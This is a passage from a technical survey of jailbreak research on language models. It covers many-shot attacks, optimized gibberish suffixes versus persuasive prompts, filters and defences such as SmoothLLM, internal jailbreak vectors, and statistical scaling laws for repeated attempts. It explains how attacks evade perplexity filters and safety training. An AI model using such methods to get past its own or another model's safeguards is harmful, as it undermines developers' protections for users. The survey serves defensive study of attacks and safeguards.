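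|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

On artificial text, the Bayesian law was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. On the chat models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. A law with a fixed ratio can compete here partly because Arora and colleagues measured errors in the probability rather than in the NLL, so a poor fit near certainty adds little to the measured error. They do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

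They also used the law to study what happens when training suppresses a behaviour. The small transformers had learned from five artificial sources in equal shares. They fine-tuned these models on one source, then showed them examples from the other four. Light fine-tuning greatly reduced the fitted priors of the four sources but had little effect on the models' knowledge of them, so examples could still bring the suppressed behaviour back. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to prevent this. Preference optimization damaged the models' knowledge more. It even lowered the probabilities for the favoured source, and all four laws fitted worse as this training continued.

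A comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. The chat version had lower fitted priors for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still made the harmful source almost certain, which agrees with the fixed slopes that Anil and colleagues found. However, the fitted numbers describe the model's actual priors and knowledge only if the Bayesian law is correct, and rival laws fit the chat models about as well.

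### Training that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later did change the slope by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles. Half of the attacks used the model's real labels for the user's and assistant's turns, and half used invented ones. Attackers have to invent labels if the company running the model removes the real ones from users' text.

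For attacks meant to make the model insult the user, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001. After 48 examples, two AI judges rated 3% to 4% of the original model's answers as appropriate, and 97% to 100% of the fine-tuned model's. After fine-tuning, the slope was also zero or slightly positive on two of the three sets of harmful questions. On the third it was still −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would return on that set at about 256 examples, which would need a prompt about four times the length limit they used.

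They attribute the difference from earlier results to the attacks with invented labels in their training data. Length may also matter. Their training attacks contained 8 to 65 examples and their test attacks at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested models on attacks up to three times as long as those used in training. The slopes might not stay flat for attacks much longer than those in the training data.

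Anil and colleagues had worried that preventing the attack might also damage ordinary in-context learning. In the later experiment, the fine-tuned model was as good as the original at learning an unfamiliar task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Its main drawback was in long ordinary conversations, where judges comparing the two models' replies preferred the original's. In Bayesian terms, the training seems to have reduced r to nearly 1 for examples of a misbehaving assistant while leaving other examples informative.

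### Order and filler

If examples were independent evidence, their order would not matter. Anil and colleagues put 20 examples of refusals before a 205-example attack, and its success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. A warning placed both before and after the attack reduced its success rate to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a single refusal after the final request greatly reduced the success of such attacks. Under Bayes' rule, one refusal could outweigh several compliant examples. If a compliant source refuses only once in a thousand requests, a refusal cancels about ten examples that each double the odds of a compliant source (r = 2). That still doesn't explain why 20 refusals at the start did so little, although the experiments used different models.

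Chen and colleagues explain their result by treating each example as a small fine-tuning step that happens as the model reads. In two open models, the activation for a harmful request moved steadily towards the region of harmless requests as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. However, their formula averages the steps instead of adding them, so it does not itself predict more movement from more examples. The formula also assumes that the added refusal changes the activation of the request before it. Causal masking makes this impossible in these models, so the refusal must act on later positions.

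The content of the examples may matter less than the Bayesian account requires. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled long prompts with harmful answers, harmless answers or meaningless text. On several Llama chat models, the harmless answers and meaningless text worked at least as well as the harmful answers. Meaningless text is not evidence that the source answers everything, though harmless answers could be. The success rate also sometimes fell and then rose again as the prompt grew, whereas consistent evidence should only raise it.

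These prompts already included an instruction meant to weaken refusals, so the filler may have helped that instruction work rather than causing compliance by itself. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as the Bayesian account predicts. Long prompts may therefore weaken the effects of safety training in a way that has little to do with inference from examples.

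### Whether a long prompt is an adversarial example

A many-shot prompt can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and anyone who reads it can see the pattern, whereas the change to the panda image is small and hidden. The prompt also exploits the model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples, which people rely on whenever they show a model the format they want.

The linear theory is the closest parallel, because each example adds log r to the log-odds much as each pixel change adds a little to a classifier's score. But the pixel changes contain no information about whether the picture shows a gibbon. The examples are evidence of what text is likely to follow, so a base model that ignored them would predict text less well. Under the power law, the effect also grows more slowly than a simple sum would.

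The theory of non-robust features explains this attack poorly, because the pattern is visible and survives changes of format. When Anil and colleagues relabelled, translated or swapped the speakers' names, the intercept moved but the slope hardly changed. The theory of scarce data explains the slope no better, because more training of the usual kind left it in place, while training on 4,000 conversations of a different kind flattened most of the curves.

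The prompt meets the broad definition of an adversarial example. A defender of the geometric theory could argue that it is also a worst-case input in a high-dimensional space, since each added example gives the attacker more tokens to choose and refusal training can cover only a tiny fraction of all long prompts. But the power law describes an average over randomly drawn examples, while the geometric results concern what an attacker can achieve by choosing the best change. Dimension also cannot explain why varied examples worked and the same number on a single topic did not.

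The results with meaningless filler fit this reply better, because length mattered more than content, but nobody had optimized that text either. A better test would compare random examples with optimized ones in prompts of equal length. If dimension is what matters, the advantage of the optimized prompts should grow with the number of tokens the attacker can choose.

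## Unreadable suffixes compared with persuasion in plain language

Many-shot prompts and many other jailbreaks are readable from start to finish. Some place the harmful request in a story, a role-play or a list of unrelated tasks. Others argue for it, for example by appealing to an authority or a good cause. A reader can see roughly why such a prompt might work, which is not true of a GCG suffix. If the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses, theories developed for images might explain only one of them.

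The contrast between unreadable suffixes and plain-language persuasion mixes up how an attacker found a text with how the text works. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, treats these as separate questions. AutoDAN, for example, evolves fluent prompts through an automated search. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure. PRS, a random search, puts an unreadable suffix inside a handwritten template.

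### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) builds on a 2023 account by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, in which safety training fails in two ways. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these aims conflict, for example by requiring a form of answer that leaves no room for a refusal. The second is mismatched generalization, in which the model has an ability that its safety training did not cover. For example, a model may understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form.

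Both ideas fit both kinds of attack. A GCG suffix is unlike anything in the refusal examples, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery class it under mismatched generalization. But the search for a suffix also tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, so that its tendency to continue as it began conflicts with its training to refuse. A persuasive request gives the model reasons to help, and its phrasing may also be rare in the refusal examples. The account is useful for designing attacks, but it doesn't establish whether suffixes and persuasion work in the same way.

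The best-known study of persuasion is *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues. They compiled a taxonomy of persuasion techniques from decades of social science and used it to automatically generate persuasive versions of harmful requests. Within ten attempts per request, these versions succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more often than the search-based attacks of the time. A 92% success rate within ten attempts would correspond to about 22% per attempt if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The three models are now old, but readable attacks still work. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), role-play, templates and structured wrappers had the highest average success rates of the attack categories reported.

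### How improbable the text is

The most obvious difference is that suffixes are very unlikely as text. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured this with a simple model that counts how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The perplexity of a window of W tokens is

PPL = (∏ 1/P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/(W−1))

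where the product runs over every adjacent pair in the window. It is the inverse of the average probability of a pair, using a geometric average. In a window of eight tokens, seven pairs with a probability of 1/100 each give a perplexity of 100. If one of the seven has a probability of one in a billion instead, the perplexity is 1,000.

Boreiko and colleagues rejected any prompt containing an eight-token window with a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. This is very lenient, since tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would have a perplexity of 32,000 under a model that assigned them all equal probability. The filter still stopped nearly all GCG and PRS attacks, but had little effect on fluent attacks.

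The researchers then restricted each attack's search to text that passes the filter. The table gives average success on ten open models, all with a protective system prompt.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Needed from the target model | Success without filter | Success when adapted to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Adds an optimized suffix | Gradients | 28% | 24% |
| PRS | Adds a template and an optimized suffix | Token probabilities | 89% | 82% |
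| AutoDAN | Adds evolved fluent text | Token probabilities | 22% | 19% |
| BEAST | Adds a suffix built from likely tokens | Token probabilities | 10% | 10% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Answers only | 13% | 13% |

Most of the effectiveness of GCG and PRS therefore did not depend on extremely improbable text. The adapted PRS suffixes for Llama-2-7B used much more common token pairs than the original ones, and for Llama-3.1-8B even the original suffixes mostly used common pairs. This doesn't show that the suffixes became readable, because common pairs can still form nonsense. A stricter filter, which would also reject 5% of ordinary text, kept PRS's success rate on Llama-2-7B at or below about 25% in a test with 50 requests.

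PRS also combines readable and unreadable text, using a readable template with an unreadable suffix. It did far better than GCG, which uses a suffix alone, but the two attacks also search differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the template contributed. Still, PRS's 89% success rate shouldn't be attributed entirely to the suffix.

### How many changed characters an attack survives

Suffixes are also fragile. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey (2024) presents in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the answers. The analysis behind it assumes that suffixes are k-unstable, meaning that for a given request the attack still works when fewer than k of the suffix's characters change and fails when k or more do.

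SmoothLLM's protection depends heavily on k, the number of characters that must change to break the attack. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters and each has a 10% chance of changing, so that ten change on average in each copy. If k = 3, the attack survives in only about 0.2% of copies, and a majority vote almost always stops it. If k = 15, the attack survives in about 93% of copies, and the vote almost never stops it.

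The same definition could apply to a persuasive paragraph, but k would probably be much larger, since a few misspellings do not change an argument. There may be no clear threshold. Changing enough characters to destroy the argument would also make the request hard to read, so if the attack then failed, that would be little evidence about persuasion.

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) tested SmoothLLM on a collection of successful prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot attacks. On average, 29% of them still worked, so the defence probably stopped many fluent prompts too. But with the defence on, a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to an older model's only 66% of the time, down from 83%. At that strength, the character changes were evidently damaging text of every kind. In a test of GCG alone, the success rate fell consistently as the share of changed characters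 rose from zero to 50%. The average for the mixed collection doesn't show whether the success rate of fluent attacks falls more slowly.

### Access and computation

GCG needs the model's weights, whereas PAIR needs only the model's answers. In Robey's tests, PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03 to find a successful prompt, while GCG needed specialized hardware. Persuasion takes even less equipment, but the project page of *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* points out that untrained people may find it hard to write such prompts in large numbers.

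A sufficiently capable language model can supply the skill that persuasion requires. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate human attackers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. An earlier version of the paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, reports that more capable models were better attackers and that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Suffix searches have no direct equivalent of this capability gap, because they don't need an attacking model to persuade the target.

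To compare the computation that different attacks need, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, treated each attack as a search with a budget of arithmetic operations. They covered four families: token optimization, prompts that a model refines using feedback, repeated sampling with selection of the best, and genetic search. For each they fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A simple curve of this kind is

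success = a·(1 − e^(−bC))

where C is the computation spent, a is the ceiling and b is how quickly the attack approaches it. Prompting methods generally achieved more per operation than token optimization, and they combined high success with text that was hard to detect. Misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other kinds of harm.

Part of the difference comes from the amount of computation in each step. In the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, one GCG step ran the model on 128 candidate suffixes and computed a gradient, while one step of a template attack generated a single answer and had a judge score it. PAIR also had to run a 7-billion-parameter attacking model. To reach 50% success on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, PAIR therefore needed nearly as many operations as GCG, 16 trillion compared with 20 trillion. On the 7-billion-parameter version, PAIR needed 39 trillion, about a tenth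 as many as GCG.

Prompting also improved the attack more per step when Wang and colleagues compared prompt-based and token-based updates from the same starting point. A language model can rewrite a whole paragraph at once, using phrasing learned from human writing, whereas GCG swaps one token at a time. These differences could explain the gap even if both methods exploit the same weakness, so the compute results are weak evidence that they exploit different ones.

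These results also seem to conflict with those of Boreiko and colleagues, in which PAIR came nearly last. But a method can be efficient at small budgets and still have a low maximum success rate. The target model matters too. PAIR succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, but on only 2% to 15% of requests to the Llama models that Boreiko and colleagues gave a protective system prompt. The two studies also used different judges.

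### Whether the same training stops both

If both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness, training that makes a model more resistant to one should usually help against the other. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested models from successive stages of training, so their results allow a rough check of this. The table gives attack success after ten steps.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Stock templates |
|---|---|---|---|
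| Tulu 3 8B after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference optimization | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning for safety | 67% | 75% | 83% |

On Tulu 3, success rose at each stage for all three attacks, as we would expect if they exploited a shared weakness. On Qwen3-4B, safety training made PAIR less successful but nearly doubled GCG's success rate, which is hard to explain with a single weakness. However, GCG searched for only ten steps, which is very short, and it targeted one fixed phrase of agreement. Safety training may just have made the model more likely to begin its response with that phrase.

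Training against perturbed embeddings showed a clearer difference between the two kinds of attack. On Llama-3-8B, it stopped most GCG attacks but few of the fluent requests generated by a diffusion model. The same kind of training worked against PAIR, which also writes fluent prompts, on several other models, so its effect varies among fluent attacks too.

### Attention to the harmful request

Inside the model, the two kinds of attack look more alike. Hu, Chen and Ho measured how much attention the last position of the prompt pays to the harmful request when the model is about to write its first token. For each attention head, they added up the attention weights on the request's tokens and divided the total with the attack by the total without it:

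attention rate = p(with attack) / p(without attack)

The researchers ran GCG for 2,000 steps with 60-token suffixes on 100 requests and four models. On Gemma-2-9B, the median rate across attention heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to 0.3 at the end. The other three models showed the same pattern, which the researchers call attention slipping.

Extra tokens always take some attention from the others, because the attention weights add up to 1. On Gemma, the first 0.2 of the drop came before any optimization. The suffix length then stayed the same, so it cannot explain the further fall to 0.3.

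AutoDAN and many-shot prompts don't develop from failure to success as conveniently, so Hu, Chen and Ho worked backwards from finished prompts, replacing between 12.5% and 100% of the surrounding text with a placeholder. As they restored more of the text, attacks succeeded more often and the attention rate fell. The pattern appeared with an unreadable suffix, fluent text around the request, and a long series of examples before it.

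This comparison lacks an important control, which is harmless text of the same length that leaves the refusal intact. A meaningful sentence may attract more attention than a row of placeholders even if it has nothing to do with jailbreaking, so the comparison doesn't show how much slipping is specific to successful attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured other kinds of text, and GCG suffixes dominated more than any of them, including a handwritten jailbreak. Fluent attacks may therefore draw attention away from the request in the same way as suffixes, but less strongly.

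The measure also requires the harmful request to have the same wording with and without the attack. Persuasive prompts like those of Zeng and colleagues usually rewrite the request as part of the argument, as does PAIR, so there is no fixed set of tokens to compare. The AutoDAN results concern readable text placed around a request, so they are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

As a defence, Hu, Chen and Ho sharpened the attention weights by dividing the scores by a number T below 1 before the softmax. With T = 0.5, two tokens with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would get 0.84 and 0.16. In the mixed collection of successful prompts, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 51% and hardly affected ordinary answers. But sharpening favours whichever token already has the most attention, which may be part of the attack. The researchers suggest the model may then lose track of the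 request and fail to give a useful harmful answer. The defence can therefore work without restoring attention to the request, so its success is not clear evidence that slipping causes jailbreaks.

### How different attacks change the representation of harm

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models, using 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they measured a model's middle-layer activations at the last token of the instruction, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference. They call this average a jailbreak vector. The vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

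The vectors also had similar effects. The researchers took attacks that had worked and subtracted a vector from the activations while the model ran. On the three models for which they could make a GCG vector, subtracting it stopped every attack tested, including role-plays and split-up requests. Subtracting vectors from readable jailbreaks stopped at least 86% of attacks on average, and also worked against GCG. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 71% of attacks working. When the researchers added the GCG vector to the activations during plain harmful requests, those three models complied 79% to 93% of the time.

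This is the best evidence that gibberish and readable attacks have something in common. However, the researchers took the vectors at a position where the model's activations already reflect whether it will refuse. Each vector is the difference between activations on prompts that mostly led to compliance and activations on prompts that mostly led to refusal, so each probably contains the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Subtracting any of them would then restore refusal, regardless of how the attack had removed it.

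The researchers measured how strongly each prompt activated a direction that separates harmful from harmless questions. Successful jailbreaks of most types weakened this signal, but the size of the drop didn't match how often they succeeded. On Vicuna-13B, hiding the request among creative writing tasks produced one of the largest drops but succeeded only 33% of the time. On Qwen1.5-14B, a role-play with an evil persona produced a fairly small drop and succeeded 97% of the time. That could mean that the model still detected the harm but prioritized following instructions, as the idea of competing objectives would suggest.

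Two other studies also describe both shared and separate effects. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that varied jailbreaks all caused a classifier trained on the model's activations to label harmful prompts as safe, but the strength of this effect differed in about the last ten layers. According to Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, a 2026 study by Ball and others found that jailbreak strategies differ in how they alter the representation of harm.

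### A common last step with different causes

The evidence from inside the models fits the idea that many kinds of input can switch off the same refusal mechanism. Angell and colleagues' results fit this too, since role-play, encodings and a few suffixes all transferred better between models with similar representations. But nearly all successful jailbreaks end in compliance, so measurements taken just before the answer are bound to show similarities, and they are weaker evidence of how each attack caused the model to comply.

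Causal masking prevents a suffix from changing the model's activations on the request before it. If those activations mark the request as harmful, the suffix can only affect how later positions use that information. A story or an argument placed before the request, however, can change the activations on the request itself. Measuring activations at the request's tokens could therefore distinguish the two kinds of attack, even if they look identical at the end of the prompt.

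Together with the differences in fragility and the results on Qwen3-4B and perturbed embeddings, this suggests that unreadable suffixes and plain-language persuasion have separate causes but share a last step. A defence at that step could therefore work against both, while one aimed at strange text or small shifts in the embeddings may stop only suffixes. This remains uncertain because nobody has yet compared the two kinds of attack on the same models with equally thorough searches.

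### Applying continuous theories to fluent text

A persuasive prompt can replace every word of the original request, so it isn't limited to small changes. It can also change what the right answer is. If a user claims to be a nurse, a question about drug doses may deserve a fuller reply, whereas a picture of a panda still shows a panda after an attacker changes a few pixel values. The image theories assume that the correct label stays the same, so for fluent text they can apply directly only to requests that a model should refuse whatever reasons the user gives.

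Boreiko and colleagues propose the perplexity limit as a text counterpart to the perturbation budget. It limits which prompts an attacker may send, but not how far they may be from an original, so theorems about nearby points don't apply. The success rate of persuasion also suggests a different kind of failure. Random noise as small as an adversarial change rarely alters an image classifier's answer, so the attacker has to search for a direction that does. If roughly one in five persuasive versions of a request succeeds, the attacker hardly needs to search. This looks more like ordinary error on inputs that refusal training covered poorly, which is closest to the theory of scarce data.

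The theories explain more about what happens inside the network. By the middle layers, a persuasive prompt has become a set of continuous vectors, and the distance between its last activation and that of the plain request is well defined. The steering experiments suggest that the later layers respond similarly to a shift in one direction across many requests, as the linear theory predicts. The theory doesn't explain how an argument produces such a shift.

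Researchers could at least measure the size of the shift. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues split a suffix's effect into a push against the refusal direction and a movement at right angles to it, and the same formulas work for any prompt. If persuasion succeeded with a small total movement, mostly along the refusal direction, then a sentence that looks like a large change to a reader would make only a small change to the input of the later layers, and the theory of steep functions could apply to those layers. If persuasion also moved the activation a long way in many other directions, the model would be treating the prompt as a different request.

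## Probability models of when an attack succeeds

The image theories describe a classifier that gives each input one label. A language model gives a probability to every possible text, and a model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 still complies once. Several researchers have built theories of jailbreaks on this fact, without relying on gradients or small changes to the input. They calculate how long a prompt must be, or how many attempts an attacker needs, to get an answer the model rarely gives.

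### A model as a mixture of two sources

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. They write the probability that the model gives to any text as

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved source with a small weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A prompt that P₋ would be likely to write shifts the weight towards P₋, by the same Bayesian updating as in many-shot prompts.

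Their theorem needs two conditions. P₋ must keep behaving badly after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ. The two sources must also stay distinguishable, so that each further sentence from P₋ raises the expected log-odds of P₋ over P₊ by more than β. There is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)·(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

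If the ill-behaved source has a weight of one in a billion, β is 5, and ε is 0.1, then five sentences are enough. Making that source another billion times rarer adds about four more. If a developer generated 100 answers each time and returned the best-behaved one, the attack would need less than one additional sentence.

According to the paper's abstract, such prompts exist for any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework, which exclude some models. In a model where each sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, whatever came before it, harmful behaviour has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because the theorem requires a fixed weight, α, on a source that keeps behaving badly, and here that weight would have to shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. Safety training is meant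 to produce something like this model. The fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery, which flattened most of the many-shot curves, came fairly close to it for one kind of prompt.

The mixture also describes the probability of the whole text, including the user's prompt. Safety training mostly changes how a model answers, and it could in principle teach the model to ignore what a prompt implies about its source.

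Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Because nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used its sentences to prompt the original. The original's behaviour approached that of the copy after about three sentences, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The original therefore behaved like a mixture for this trait. But sounding disagreeable is much milder than giving harmful instructions, and the fine-tuned copy may not resemble any component of the original.

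### An attacker who moves the output

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) adapted a proof about image classifiers. They split a prompt into a concept, which is what the user wants to know about, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. If a concept has n possible answers, the model's output is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1, which can be represented as a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The harmful zone contains every point at which harmful answers have a total probability of at least p.

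In the image theories, the attacker may move the input by a distance ε. Here the attacker may use very different wording, but can move the output by at most ε towards the harmful zone. Su and colleagues consider a model drawn at random from those that training might produce. They prove that the attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − c·(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, and a grows with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The factor c is the density of trained models in the part of the safe zone more than ε from the harmful zone, relative to an even spread.

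Suppose 101 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful and p is 1%. Ignoring constant factors, a is then about 29, and 1 − Φ(29) is smaller than 10⁻¹⁸⁰. If training spread models evenly over the space, nearly all of them would give harmful answers without any attack. Chat models that refuse direct requests are not spread evenly. Models that give one particular refusal a probability of at least half occupy only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the space, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If training produced only such models, all more than ε from the harmful zone, c would be at least 10³⁰¹ and the guaranteed probability would be negative. The factor U causes the same problem in the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. Su and colleagues say that their result requires models not to be concentrated in an extremely safe area.

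Su and colleagues' theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about the attacker. It assumes an attacker who can already change the output, whereas Shafahi and colleagues had to prove that a small change to the input changes the label. The theorem therefore can't explain why some wording changes the output.

Su and colleagues also assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible. This assumption is better supported, because other researchers had already gotten such answers from chat models by varying the sampling settings. Su and colleagues trace the problem to a penalty in preference optimization for moving away from the earlier model's answers. They changed the penalty so that, on harmful requests, it compared the new model with the earlier model's answers to a safer version of the request. Across ten attacks and plain requests, the average success rate fell from 42.0% to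 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The change helped a little, but the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

### Why repeated attempts can follow a power law

Other models predict success from the number of attempts rather than from the prompt. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. With p = 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 attempts and about 0.004% for 1,000.

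Requests differ in difficulty, however. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the average chance that all N attempts fail is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

This average follows a power law, so it falls far more slowly than an exponential. It is 1% after 99 attempts and 0.1% after 999. Most of the requests for which all N attempts fail have a p below roughly 1/N, and if p is spread evenly across requests, about one request in N has a p that low.

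Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate eventually falls as N^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies that the density has this shape near zero. With b = 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the failure rate to a tenth.

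Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on data from Best-of-N attacks that Hughes and colleagues ran in 2024 on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The average across requests followed a power law for models from the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini families. On Llama-3-8B it fell faster than any power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the requests were very hard for this model, since the attack succeeded on every one within the allowed number of attempts.

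The distribution of p can therefore be used for forecasting. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the results of n attempts per request. For large N, their forecast is

failure(N) = failure(n)·(n/N)^α

where α is the fitted exponent, not Wolf's mixture weight. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should survive 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, their forecasts of success after 1,000 were off by between one and two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The fitted numbers apply only to the chosen set of requests.

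The best attack can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often than a trained suffix generator on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. This can happen if, for example, one attack always works on half of the requests and never on the rest, while another works 10% of the time on every request. The first attack's success rate is 50% regardless of the number of attempts, while the second's rises from 10% after one attempt to 79% after 15.

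Developers have started to report both measures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attempts rarely succeeded in areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, but a persistent automated search still succeeded in most test scenarios. That search can adapt as it goes, so its attempts are not independent and the formulas above may not describe it.

### From a power law to exponential growth

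Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, asked how an adversarial prompt changes this curve. They sampled many answers to harmful requests, both with and without text produced by GCG or AutoDAN. Without an attack, the chance that all k answers were safe fell roughly as k^(−ν). With a strong attack, it fell as

C·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

The extra factor makes the failure rate fall exponentially. Under attack, the curve for the small Llama-3.2-3B clearly departed from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, labelled GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed close to one.

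The same averaging produces both curves. A power law needs some requests for which p is almost zero. Suppose an attack raises p to at least 2% on every request and spreads it evenly from there to 1. The average failure rate becomes

0.98^k / (k + 1)

After ten samples, this is 7.4%, compared with 9.1% without the minimum. That difference would be hard to detect. After 500 samples, the rate is about one in 12 million with the minimum and one in 500 without it. Halder and colleagues prove the general result, in which μ depends on the highest probability of a safe answer that any request can approach. If that probability is 1, μ is zero and only the power law remains.

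### A spin glass with unsafe valleys

Halder and colleagues use a spin glass, a model from physics, to explain why an attack would create such a minimum. A spin is a variable that is either +1 or −1. In a spin glass, random interactions favour different combinations of values in different groups of spins, and no arrangement of the spins satisfies every interaction. Similarly, if three people sit at two tables and each pair wants to sit apart, at least two of them have to share. The better an arrangement satisfies the interactions, the lower its energy. A spin glass with many spins has many separate groups of low-energy arrangements, called basins or valleys.

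In their model, an answer is a string of spins, as if the language had only two tokens, and the prompt sets the interactions between the spins. Answers with lower energy are more probable, so most answers come from a few deep valleys in the energy. The researchers label some of the most probable valleys unsafe. An attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls the spins towards the centres of the unsafe valleys.

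A weak field makes unsafe answers somewhat more likely, but some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, which gives a power law. Under a strong field, even the safest prompts still have some chance of getting an unsafe answer, which gives exponential growth. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* equates short injected prompts with a weak field and long ones with a strong field. It reports broadly similar behaviour in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

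The spin glass mechanism can produce both laws, but the curves are weak evidence for it, because any process that raises the lowest value of p above zero would add the same exponential factor. The language model's answers could provide better evidence, for instance if they formed a hierarchy of clusters like the valleys in the spin glass, and a longer suffix moved probability between clusters as predicted.

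### The trap model's objection

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law and that the exponential part may come from testing too few requests. The model borrows from the physics of particles escaping from traps of random depth. The chance that one altered version of a request gets an unsafe answer is

p = e^(−A − H/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request and varies between requests along a normal curve. H is a further barrier that varies between altered versions of the same request, and T is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random.

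In this model, the logarithm of a request's average success rate is also roughly normal. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires, so the exponent rises roughly in proportion to log N. Biroli tested this by adding random noise to the embeddings of 400 harmful requests to two Qwen2.5 models. He fitted the trap model to one run, with 100 noisy versions of each request and 300 answers to each version. The fitted model then predicted the share of surviving requests in a separate run, with 10,000 new versions and one answer to each, with a typical error of about 23%. The Beta distribution's predictions were off by a factor of 1.7 for one Qwen model and 1.9 for the other.

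The fitted barriers also show the effect of chat training. For the median request, the probability model implies that one noisy version succeeds about 49% of the time on the base Qwen2.5-7B model and 1.2% of the time on the chat model. On the 3-billion-parameter chat model, a linear readout of the activations at the end of the prompt accounted for 69% of the variation between noisy versions of the same request. Much of the apparent randomness in a single attempt is therefore determined before the language model starts to answer.

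The objection to the exponential part is simple. An average over a finite set of requests is a sum of exponentials, and after enough attempts only the hardest request contributes much to it. If that request succeeds with probability p_min, the average over P requests ends as

(1 − p_min)^N / P

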